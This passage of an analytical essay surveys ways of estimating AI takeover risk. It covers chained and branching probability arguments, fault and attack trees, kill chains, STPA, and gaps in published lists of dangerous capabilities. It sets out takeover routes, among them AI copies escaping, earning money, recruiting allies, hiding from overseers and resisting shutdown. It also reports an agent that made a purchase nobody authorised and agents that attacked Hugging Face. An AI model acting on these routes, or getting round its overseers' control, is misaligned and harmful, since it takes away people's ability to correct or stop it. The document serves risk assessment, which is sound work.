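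Arbital identifies several errors that can produce such a result. People estimate each stage's probability as it looks from the start, when they should assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. Even those who know this rule don't adjust their estimates enough when they are only imagining that success. People also overlook ways to skip a stage, and they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones. A motivated sceptic can always add stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

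The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The entry accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable. Bettors in the March markets also knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, such as by what margins and against which rivals, while Silver's estimate had to cover every way he might pass them. Silver probably updated too little, but we can't tell by how much from one election.

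Carlsmith thinks possible bias in one method doesn't make the alternatives better. Some events require many things to happen, and an argument with few premises can hide that. This is a good reply, because someone who gives "an AI gets power and keeps it" a single probability of 50% has still made assumptions about money, computers, secrecy and human resistance, but nobody can inspect them.

He accepts that his list leaves out some routes. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that premise 2 requires. He therefore treats his figure as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. That seems a modest allowance for all the omitted routes, and he admits that its size is "especially unprincipled".

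### Disaster by any of several routes

A more basic objection is that Carlsmith breaks down the conditions for catastrophe when he should break down the conditions for avoiding it. His argument is conjunctive, meaning that all of its premises must hold, whereas in a disjunctive argument any one is enough. Nate Soares makes a disjunctive argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes at over 90%, because he thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous. To avoid ruin, the state of the world has to allow a safe deployment, researchers have to solve the technical problem, and the organisations that build the system have to act well. Any one failure could be enough to cause ruin.

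If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of going right, humanity would have only a 12.5% chance of surviving. Soares therefore multiplies the probabilities of the requirements for survival, while Carlsmith multiplies those of the requirements for catastrophe. Soares anticipates the objection that this is the same fallacy in reverse. He accepts that the three successes are correlated because they all depend on humanity's general competence, which makes survival more likely than the product, but he thinks that competence is low.

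There is no logical reason to prefer either approach, because any event that needs several conditions can also fail to happen in several ways. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what happens if nobody does anything unusual. Carlsmith treats safety as the normal state and asks what would have to go wrong, while Soares treats ruin as the normal state. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly objects that Carlsmith's way of dividing the risk may bias readers towards low estimates. It suggests that readers ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

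A disjunctive argument can also apply to capability alone. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that AI might have over humans in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical ability, and claims that many of them would each be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. If so, showing that an AI lacks one of these advantages gives little reassurance.

The fullest version is Sotala's chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). Kaj Sotala, a researcher, thought that concentrating on one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, had two bad effects. It hid other possibilities, and it invited the fair criticism that the story had too many specific details. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), sorts the alternatives along five dimensions:

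- how large an advantage the AI gains, either decisive (enough for world domination) or major (enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths)
- how capable it must be before it turns against people
- where its capability comes from, such as rapid self-improvement, a gradual shift of power to AIs, or a few "crucial capabilities"
- how it gains autonomy, by escaping, by being released on purpose, or by giving advice that nobody dares to reject
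- whether there is one AI or several

Choosing one entry from each dimension produces a scenario. The familiar takeover scenario combines a decisive advantage, rapid self-improvement and escape by a single AI. In another, a company makes increasingly questionable decisions on its AI adviser's advice until society can't stop the company. In a third, several weak AIs rebel early despite poor odds, because each expects a stronger rival to act if it waits.

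Crucial capabilities matter most for testing. Sotala points out that an AI doesn't need to be superhuman at everything if it is good enough at something like cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. The level at which a skill becomes dangerous depends on the world's defences, so it can change even when the AI stays the same.

Some of his scenarios are not takeovers, such as those in which weak AIs rebel early and do terrible damage but people contain them. Including every catastrophe in which AI turns on people adds routes and raises the probability, but partly because the estimate then covers more than takeover.

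### Why alternatives don't simply add up

Disjunctive arguments can make almost any event look likely, just as conjunctive ones can make almost any event look unlikely. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, someone who lists many routes to an event, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them together will get a large total whatever the event is. The post acknowledges that people rarely do this sum explicitly, and more often just call the case disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit.

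Sotala's table shows how easily routes multiply. If we treat the threshold for rebellion as either low or high, the table's most detailed entries give 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. Some make little sense, and many differ only in why somebody released the AI, so they aren't 648 separate reasons to worry.

The routes also overlap. Sotala (2016) notes in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, that an AI might gain power gradually and later find a way to make itself far more powerful. If five routes each have a 20% chance of working, adding the chances gives 100%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if the routes are independent, but only 20% if all five depend on exactly the same thing, such as an AI good enough at deception. A shared cause therefore makes it less likely that at least one of many alternatives works, though it makes a long chain of required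 steps more likely to succeed. Formal trees with AND and OR gates can represent both effects if they include the shared cause.

### Choosing where to stop

One reason for an analyst to stop dividing a part is that it can be measured, as renting a server can. The drawback is that the analysis then focuses on whatever is easy to test. Premise 5 would be split into dozens of measurable skills, while a government's willingness to act would remain one large guess. Success rates are also usually measured on separate tasks, so multiplying them repeats the error of ignoring what success at earlier steps implies about later ones.

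Where no test exists, the analyst can stop dividing a part once it falls within somebody's expertise. Few people know enough to judge all of premise 5, but a security specialist can judge the hacking and a finance specialist can judge the financial parts. But each expert tends to imagine an otherwise normal world. The finance specialist may assume that banks are working as usual, when the scenario has already had an AI break into their computers. Somebody has to tell each expert what has already happened in the scenario, and that person may have no expertise in any of the parts.

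It also makes sense to stop when a further split would change no decision. The division by Cappelen and colleagues does well by this standard because its parts call for different responses. A technical plateau would require little action against extinction. People hoping for a cultural plateau have reason to use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Alignment calls for technical work and perhaps for treating AI systems well, and oversight calls for better monitoring. Dividing technical plateau into "the data run out" and "the designs are inadequate" would make the argument longer without changing this advice. But whether a split matters depends on who is deciding and when. A company choosing which tests to run needs much more detail about hacking than a legislator considering a ban, and a detail that is useless today may matter once a new safeguard becomes available.

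These rules can lead to different grains for the same scenario. Estimating at two of them then helps, because if the totals disagree, at least one of the probabilities is wrong. Carlsmith tried this with a three-premise version, using 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. By his own account he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence. A better check would be to give the two versions to different people who haven't seen each other's totals.

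## Fault trees, attack trees and kill chains

A chain of premises describes one path to an outcome, but an AI might have several paths to a takeover, each with its own requirements. AI researchers have borrowed diagrams that reliability engineers and security analysts developed for this kind of problem. The methods differ mostly in what the analyst assumes about the adversary.

### Three borrowed methods

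A fault tree starts with one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to its causes. AND and OR gates join the levels, and the branches end in "basic events" that the analyst doesn't divide further. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. That study also used event trees, which work forwards from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and branch according to whether each safety system works.

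A classical fault tree assumes that nobody is trying to bring about the top event, so a worn pump, for example, is no more likely to fail when the backup generator is out of service.

An attack tree uses the same gates as a fault tree, but its top event is an attacker's goal. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in a 1999 article. Analysts often label the lowest branches with costs as well as probabilities. The attacker has to pay for every branch below an AND gate, but only for the cheapest branch below an OR gate. This assumes the attacker can compare the routes and choose among them, so strengthening the defences on one route helps only until another becomes cheaper.

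A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divides cyberattacks into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker studies the target, prepares the attack, gets in, keeps access, and then does what they came to do. Analysts using a kill chain assume that the attacker has to complete every stage in sequence, so a defender who stops one stage stops all the later ones.

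That is true of a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. Lockheed Martin's stages also describe an attack from outside the network. An AI agent that a company has installed on its own network already has access that an outsider would need several stages to gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) presents its own sequence from an AI-related hazard to catastrophe, but notes that a pathway may begin at a later stage and that some steps may happen together.

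### A worked example

The following tree is invented, and its numbers are purely illustrative. Takeover requires A and at least one of the two routes.

- A: the AI has goals and access that last (0.5)
- Route 1: it obtains resources (B, 0.6) *and* succeeds at hacking (C, 0.5)
- Route 2: it succeeds at persuasion (D, 0.4) *and* gains institutional authority (E, 0.3)

If all five events are independent, route 1 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and route 2 has 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The chance that at least one works is

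1 − (0.70 × 0.88) = 0.384,

and multiplying by 0.5 for A gives the top event a probability of 0.192.

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together bring about the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, {A, B, C} and {A, D, E}. The set {A, B, C, D} would also lead to takeover, but it isn't minimal because the AI doesn't need D. The two minimal sets have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.06. Adding them gives 0.21, which double-counts the cases where both routes work. Those cases have a probability of 0.018, and subtracting it gives 0.192 again.

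The cut sets are useful even to someone who distrusts every number in the tree. They show that preventing A would be enough to prevent takeover. If defenders can't prevent A, they have to block at least one other event on each route, such as hacking and persuasion. Perfect computer security alone would still leave the route {A, D, E} open.

The figure of 0.192 assumes that the AI can try both routes and that failing at one doesn't reduce its chance of succeeding at the other. If any failed attempt would get the AI shut down, it has to choose one route, and route 1 is better, with a total of 0.15. Suppose defenders then reduce its chance of successful hacking from 0.5 to 0.1. The total for route 1 falls to 0.03, but the AI can switch to route 2, which has a total of 0.06. An analyst who forgets that the AI can switch will estimate the remaining risk at half its actual value.

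### Trees of AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a scenario much like Bostrom's, in which an AI improves itself until it can dominate the world. Catastrophe requires all six of the tree's conditions. Three concern the AI gaining power: superintelligence by self-improvement is possible, somebody builds an AI that can start the process, and containment fails. The other three concern what the AI does with that power: humans fail to make its goals safe, it doesn't make them safe itself, and nobody can deter it.

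The tree divides further below these conditions. For example, the starting AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain. To make an emulation, people would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model. Barrett and Baum include "other" branches for possibilities they haven't thought of, although nobody can use such a branch to decide what to test. They assign no probabilities and treat each event as either true or false.

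Barrett and Baum don't know which gate to use for some parts of their tree, so they mark these places "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. One such part covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts to improve itself, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable. If any one of the four would be enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If developers need all four, a single failure is enough for safety to fail, which is an OR gate. The choice of gate can affect the result more than any of the individual probabilities. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the AND gate gives a 6% chance of overall failure and the OR gate gives 94%.

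Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. The second version fits their definitions better, since either safeguard would be enough if it worked.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) has a wider scope and builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. Its model connects hypotheses about how advanced AI might arise, how quickly it might improve, whether it might learn unintended goals and whether safety research could help. The project's software can combine probability estimates for all of these. An arrow between two hypotheses means that learning about the first should change the estimate of the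 second, but not necessarily that the first causes the second.

The project's model has two kinds of end state, which *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes as "points of no return". In one, an AI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, AI systems gain influence gradually without any single group having such an advantage. The model doesn't cover the catastrophe itself in detail, because it could happen in so many ways.

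Neither model covers the tasks an AI would have to carry out in much detail. In Barrett and Baum's tree, persuasion appears mainly under the condition that containment fails, as a way for the AI to get past the people guarding it. These models are better for locating disagreements about whether dangerous systems will exist and whether safeguards will hold. A tester who wants to know how much hacking skill is too much would need a tree that breaks the later stages into smaller steps.

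### Which stages AI makes cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply a kill chain to one of those tasks in much more detail. They ask which stages AI would let a human attacker complete with fewer resources. They argue that complex attacks have mostly been limited to well-resourced groups because some stages take a lot of time, money and expertise, and that the main risk is that AI will greatly reduce those requirements.

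"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" analyses more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selects seven representative types of attack. For each type, it uses breach records and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that have been hardest for attackers, and then chooses tests that match them. If an attack's three stages take 10, 10 and 80 hours of skilled work, an AI that halves the first stage saves 5 hours, while one that halves the last saves 40. A general score for hacking ability wouldn't distinguish between the two.

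The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30% of those about writing malicious software, 11% of those about gathering information and about 6% of those about exploiting weaknesses. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success in the last group would have doubled its rate, so the ranking of the lowest-scoring stages is weakly supported. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion applies to a model from early 2025, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only 16 months later.

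The stage-by-stage method will still be useful when those scores are out of date, but it needs changes before analysts can apply it to takeover. The framework's costs are those of a human attacker who uses AI as a tool. An AI attacker with thousands of copies may have plenty of skilled labour but little time before somebody notices. The framework also covers only one basic event in the worked tree, hacking. Security analysts can describe that event in detail because they have ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

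### Missing failure rates and shared causes

Barrett and Baum thought analysing a superintelligence catastrophe would not be fundamentally different from analysing other technological catastrophes. They are right about the logic, since AND and OR gates work the same way for any event. The difficulty lies in the information an analyst has to put into the tree.

Nuclear engineers can look up how often a type of pump has failed to start, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems gaining institutional authority against their owners' wishes. In the worked example, lowering all five probabilities by 0.2 reduces the overall probability from 0.19 to 0.04, and raising them by 0.2 increases it to 0.48. Being unsure of each number by that much therefore leaves a nearly twelvefold range for the overall probability.

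Analysts also can't check the answer against experience. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but as Jackson and colleagues observe, the events that would validate a model of AI catastrophe are the ones the model is meant to help people avoid. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who suggested partial checks. One is to vary an uncertain number and see whether the result changes much. If it doesn't, an error in that number matters less. However, a model can pass this test and still have the wrong structure.

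Shared causes distort a tree's total probability just as they distort that of a chain of premises. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models nevertheless assume that events are independent and rarely justify the assumption. Dropping it takes a lot of work because any two events might be related. Five events form ten pairs, and ten events form 45.

The worked tree shows how much difference this can make. Suppose again that the AI is equally likely to be generally competent or not, with these probabilities:

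| | A | B | C | D | E | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Less competent AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Each event has the same average probability as before, but the chance of takeover has risen from 0.19 to 0.33. Most of the increase comes from competence also affecting A, which every path to takeover requires. If competence affected only B to E and A stayed at 0.5 for both kinds of AI, the chance of takeover would be only 0.22, because the overlap between the routes partly offsets the gain within each.

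Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent these relationships but need many more probabilities. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions may need 1,024, one for each combination. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent defenders and the AI responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues mention simulating the participants or frequently updating simpler models as alternatives.

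They also suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models may produce very different estimates of a risk's size but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. That may be enough for somebody choosing a safeguard, but it would not be enough for a regulator who has to decide whether a risk is below a fixed limit.

### When nothing has failed

The freight company's agent from the first section could take over without any component breaking. Its schedules are good and its reports are accurate. The off switch works too, but by the time anyone wants to use it, doing so would stop food deliveries. Someone who builds a fault tree by asking which parts might fail could easily miss this scenario.

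System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. Its users treat safety as keeping a system within limits, and they look for interactions that could push it outside them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not Baum's co-author Anthony Barrett.) STPA has four steps, which the freight story can illustrate.

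1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. A loss might be people going hungry, and a hazardous state might be ports having no other source of schedules.
2. Draw the control structure, including who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Managers instruct the agent, the agent directs the ships, and delivery figures return to the managers.
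3. Look for unsafe control actions. An instruction can be missing when someone needs to give it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. The managers may never order a shutdown, or they may order it after the ports have become dependent. They may also restart the agent before they have found all its copies.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur. Perhaps the managers see how many deliveries arrive on time but not how many ports could manage without the agent.

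This partly answers the objection that an adaptive AI won't follow the analyst's chain of events, because the analyst studies how people are supposed to keep control and doesn't have to predict every move the AI might make. Barrett and colleagues describe one scenario in which an AI obeys a shutdown instruction only when doing so doesn't interfere with its goals. They also expect timing to be a particular problem when an AI acts much faster than the people supervising it.

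STPA doesn't supply the missing probabilities, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their detailed study covers a simple arrangement in which people control one process containing AI during operation. They leave out self-improving systems and groups of AI agents, although five of the six written scenarios compared earlier require coordination among AIs.

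It is unclear whether STPA would work for a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues note that people have used it for organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of employees who are collectively far more capable than the executive. But employees can't think many times faster than their manager or deceive people on the scale that an AI might. It may be impossible to design an effective control structure. In that case, they say, the analysis could still help by showing the designers that they shouldn't build the AI.

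## Published lists of dangerous capabilities and whether they are complete

A tree takes a long time to draw, and someone deciding what to test in a new model needs something shorter. Researchers and official bodies have published lists of dangerous capabilities that can serve this purpose. A tester who follows a list will miss whatever it omits, so it matters how the entries were chosen and whether anyone can check for gaps.

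### Three lists

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Most are offensive, such as hacking, persuasion and acquiring weapons. Others would help a misaligned system avoid oversight, such as situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell a test from real use. The list covers people misusing AI as well as misaligned AI. It leaves out harms that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them.

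The second list, in the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, is a table of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. The third is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. These apply to four risks together: loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and large-scale manipulation.

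In the table below, "partly" means that a broader entry touches on the ability.

| | Nine capabilities (2023) | Safety report table (2026) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evading oversight | Partly | Yes | Yes |
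| Hacking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acquiring weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political strategy | Yes | No | Partly |
| Inferring what people think | Partly | Yes | No |
| Using tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controlling physical systems | No | No | Yes |
| Earning money | Partly | No | No |
| Maintaining hardware | No | No | Partly |
| Coordinating with other AIs | Partly | Partly | As a propensity |
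| Working reliably | Partly | Partly | As a propensity |

Some of the gaps in the safety report's table exist because the report covers weapons and cyberattacks in other chapters. The report also mentions near the table that offensive abilities could help an AI stop people from regaining control. But someone who used the table alone as a checklist for takeover would not test for hacking.

The lists also agree less than the first five rows suggest. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found that frameworks may use the same word for different problems or different words for the same problem. The row on self-copying is an example. In the 2023 list, "self-proliferation" includes breaking out, earning money, renting computers and running many other AI systems. The safety report's entry requires only that a system can create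 or maintain copies of itself. A model that could copy its files to a new server but could never pay for the server might meet the safety report's description and fall well short of the 2023 list's.

### How experts chose the entries

Shevlane and colleagues list nine capabilities without describing how they chose them. The safety report went through much more review. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a later draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

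The code had the widest consultation. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The chairs of its safety chapter describe nine months of work involving "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Its entries therefore partly reflect what European law covers. For example, the ability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights has no equivalent in the other two lists.

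Consultation on this scale is a good way to find entries for a list, but only those that at least one participant has thought of. The participants also overlap. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-wrote the 2023 paper with 20 others, four of whom informally reviewed the safety report. Christiano and Kokotajlo, who wrote two of the takeover scenarios described earlier, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Given this overlap, it is not surprising that the lists resemble each other and the scenarios.

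### Three points without consensus

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues reported that researchers had no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller abilities make up each capability, or how strong a capability must be before it becomes dangerous.

On the first point, they compared the code's description of loss of control with the first edition of the safety report. Both included deception, autonomous replication, AI research and situational awareness. Only the safety report included persuasion, hacking, theory of mind (inferring what people think) and general research ability. The code's description also included several behaviours rather than capabilities, such as seeking power and resisting changes to one's goals. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because persuasion and hacking appear in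 the code's longer list of 14 capabilities. But the safety report's list changed within about a year. The 2026 table adds evading oversight and has no entry for AI research or hacking.

The second disagreement affects testing even when testers use the same name for a capability. If self-replication is an essential part of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model that can't copy itself lacks the capability. Otherwise, this inability rules out only one way for the model to survive.

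The third would remain even if somebody produced a perfect list, because a developer can't tell from a list of names when to stop. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that experts still disagreed about the combination and level of capabilities required. They added that agreed thresholds might not be enough, because capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed one. A model just below the limits for both hacking and persuasion could be more dangerous than one well above the limit for hacking that can't persuade anyone.

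### Why nobody can prove a list complete

A single counterexample proves a list incomplete, but proving it complete would require showing that every possible way of taking over uses only the listed capabilities. Nobody has a catalogue of those ways, and they change as the world does. For example, an AI could not have rented a server online before companies offered servers for rent. Shevlane and colleagues note that new models often display capabilities their developers did not foresee, and these may need to be added to the list too. An author could add an entry for "anything else" to cover omissions, but a tester couldn't use it.

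All three lists describe themselves as non-exhaustive, so their authors don't claim otherwise. Four checks can still find some of the missing entries.

### Deriving the list from an exhaustive division

A list of cases is certain to be complete if it divides them by whether a claim is true or false. Cappelen and colleagues start with a division of this kind, since every story in which humanity survives has to deny one of their two premises. Their next level of division has no such guarantee. For example, they list technical and cultural plateaus as reasons AI might fail to become powerful, but it might also fail because investors stopped paying for it.

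The same method works for part of a takeover. Suppose people have good reason to switch an AI off. It stays on only if nobody tries or everyone who tries fails.

- If nobody tries, either nobody in charge knows the reason or they know it and don't act. The AI may have hidden its behaviour, or persuaded them to leave it running.
- If people try and fail, either they can't reach all the machines or they reach them and don't finish the job. The AI may have copied itself elsewhere, or threatened them.

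The listed capabilities cover these examples fairly well, but they aren't the only reason people may leave the AI running or give up halfway through switching it off. People may also do so because they depend on the AI, as the ports did in the freight story. Dependence isn't a capability, so even a complete list of capabilities would leave it out.

### Comparing independent lists

If several people make lists separately, the overlap gives some indication of how much they all missed. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If the two catches contain *a* and *b* fish, and *m* fish are in both, the lake holds roughly *a* × *b* / *m* fish.

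The 2023 list has nine entries, the safety report's table has seven, and about five match. The capture-recapture formula therefore estimates a total of 9 × 7 / 5, or 12.6. The two lists together contain 11 different entries, so the estimate implies that only one or two are missing, which is almost certainly too low. The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every capability is equally likely to be listed. But these lists share an author, and some dangers, such as deception, occur to nearly everyone. Both facts increase the overlap and so reduce the estimate. The result also depends on how people divide capabilities into entries, since the code puts manipulation, persuasion and deception in one entry.

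A much larger comparison, *Solving the Right Problem*, is under way. It is a systematic review of threat models in which AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's potential. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, is working on it with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers wrote their protocol in advance, searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), and asked experts to suggest documents they had missed. They include only works that develop a threat model or a way of classifying threat models. By late May 2026 they had published a list of candidate documents but no findings.

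According to *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment, governance*, a post from the Observatory, the project is "aiming for a complete list" of these threat models. At most, it could list all those that people have written down. That would still be useful, since each threat model could be used to test the capability lists. But the number of papers that mention a capability would be a poor guide to its importance. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate with bold, often unsubstantiated claims.

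### Walking a scenario through the lists

The third check is to go through a scenario step by step and look for any step missing from the published lists. Karnofsky's scenario is a good test because its many AI copies succeed without superhuman skill.

1. The copies get onto machines that their developer doesn't control. All three lists cover self-replication.
2. They act at about the same time and towards the same end. No list gives this ability its own entry.
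3. They do paid work. Only the 2023 list mentions earning money, as one part of self-proliferation.
4. They spend the money on hardware. The 2023 list mentions renting cloud computers, but not owning machines.
5. They recruit human allies. All three lists include persuasion.
6. The allies, or machines that the AIs operate remotely, set up protected sites for the servers. Only the code has an entry for controlling physical systems.
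7. The sites keep running, which means that somebody has to replace broken parts and maintain the power supply and cooling. At best, the code's entry for physical systems covers this.
8. People try to shut the sites down and fail. The 2023 list and the code both cover hacking and weapons, which might help the AIs resist.

The walk finds three weak spots, in coordination, money and hardware. Reliability is a fourth, because it affects every step.

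Coordination is the most serious of these, since five of the six written scenarios compared earlier require it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend checking whether a model can be induced to collude with other AI systems, but class this as a test of alignment, and the code lists collusion as a propensity. Both therefore treat it mainly as a question of whether AIs would cooperate against people. But even willing copies would have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep to it without their overseers noticing, and they might be bad at that.

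Earning money is less clearly a gap, because most of the skills an AI could use to do it already have their own entries. A separate entry would still be worthwhile, because a model might have all those skills but be unable to open a bank account.

The ability to maintain hardware matters mainly at the end of a takeover scenario. Shevlane and colleagues note that an AI can outsource a capability it lacks to people or to other AI systems, so the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario could pay technicians. An AI that intended to do without people altogether would need machines that could repair other machines.

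The code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a source of risk, which makes sense for an AI that controls a power station. In a takeover, however, an AI's unreliability protects people. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-step plan without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 61%. An AI that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better. It is probably best to specify a level of reliability for every other entry, because "can hack" might mean success in one attempt out of a hundred or in nearly all of them.

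Checking against another scenario would have revealed different gaps. Stix and colleagues summarise one by Kalra and Boudreaux called "CyberChain Reaction", in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports nearly stop operating until people take the systems offline, and the AI resists removal. Hacking and evading oversight account for most of what the AI does. Checking the 2023 list or the code against this scenario alone would turn up little wrong and would not show that coordination was missing.

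### Comparing the lists with incidents

Incidents can reveal missing entries that no author thought of. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before making purchases. None of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list explains what went wrong, because the agent needed no dangerous skill. The code covers this case better because it lists tool use, unreliability and misalignment with human intent.

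This check is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, but it covers only what people have already noticed AI systems doing. An unwanted purchase reveals little about how an AI might hold on to power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test because many of OpenAI's agents took part in it.

### Lists that are too broad

A list whose author worries only about gaps can grow until every capable model meets it. The code's 14 capabilities include using tools, learning new tasks and processing more than one kind of data, such as text and images. An ordinary chatbot that can read a photograph and search the web has two of these. If all advanced models have a listed capability, finding it in a new model is no reason to think that model more dangerous than the rest.

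Shevlane and colleagues instead left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although they accepted that these could contribute to the same harms. This keeps their list short enough to distinguish between models, but it could miss a model that becomes dangerous because an ordinary skill improves.

The breadth of the entries does less harm in the code than it would in a pass-or-fail test. A rule requiring companies to stop whenever a model met any of the 14 entries would be unworkable, because it would apply to nearly every model on sale. Companies that sign the code instead use the entries as prompts to identify risks, and then have to work out how each risk might lead to harm. The chairs also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

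Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its whole profile of capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it was misaligned. Under this rule, a common skill such as tool use counts only as part of a dangerous combination. But applying the rule requires knowing which combinations are sufficient, and experts don't agree on that. A more modest improvement would be to make each broad entry specific. "Can use tools" could become "can rent a server and keep a program running on it for a month without help". Many models would fail that today or would have failed it recently, so the result would be informative, though each specific entry leaves out other ways of using tools.

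## Conditions that are not skills

A model could have every capability on the published lists and still never take over anything. It might have no goal that power would serve, or it might judge an attempt too risky. It might also run on a machine that can't reach anything worth controlling. An analyst therefore has to include conditions about motive and access as well as skills.

### When power would be worth seeking

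In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out three groups of prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek or keep power in ways nobody intended.

The agency prerequisites concern how the AI produces its behaviour. It must be able to make plans and choose among them, and its planning must drive what it does. A chatbot that invents a coup for a thriller can plan, but it isn't carrying out the coup. The AI must also consider at least one rogue plan and, if it chooses that plan, stick to it.

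The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and cares about them over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power, but hacking into other machines to get it could take longer than ten minutes.

The incentive prerequisites are met when going rogue looks better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would spend the rest of her life on the run. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears failure.

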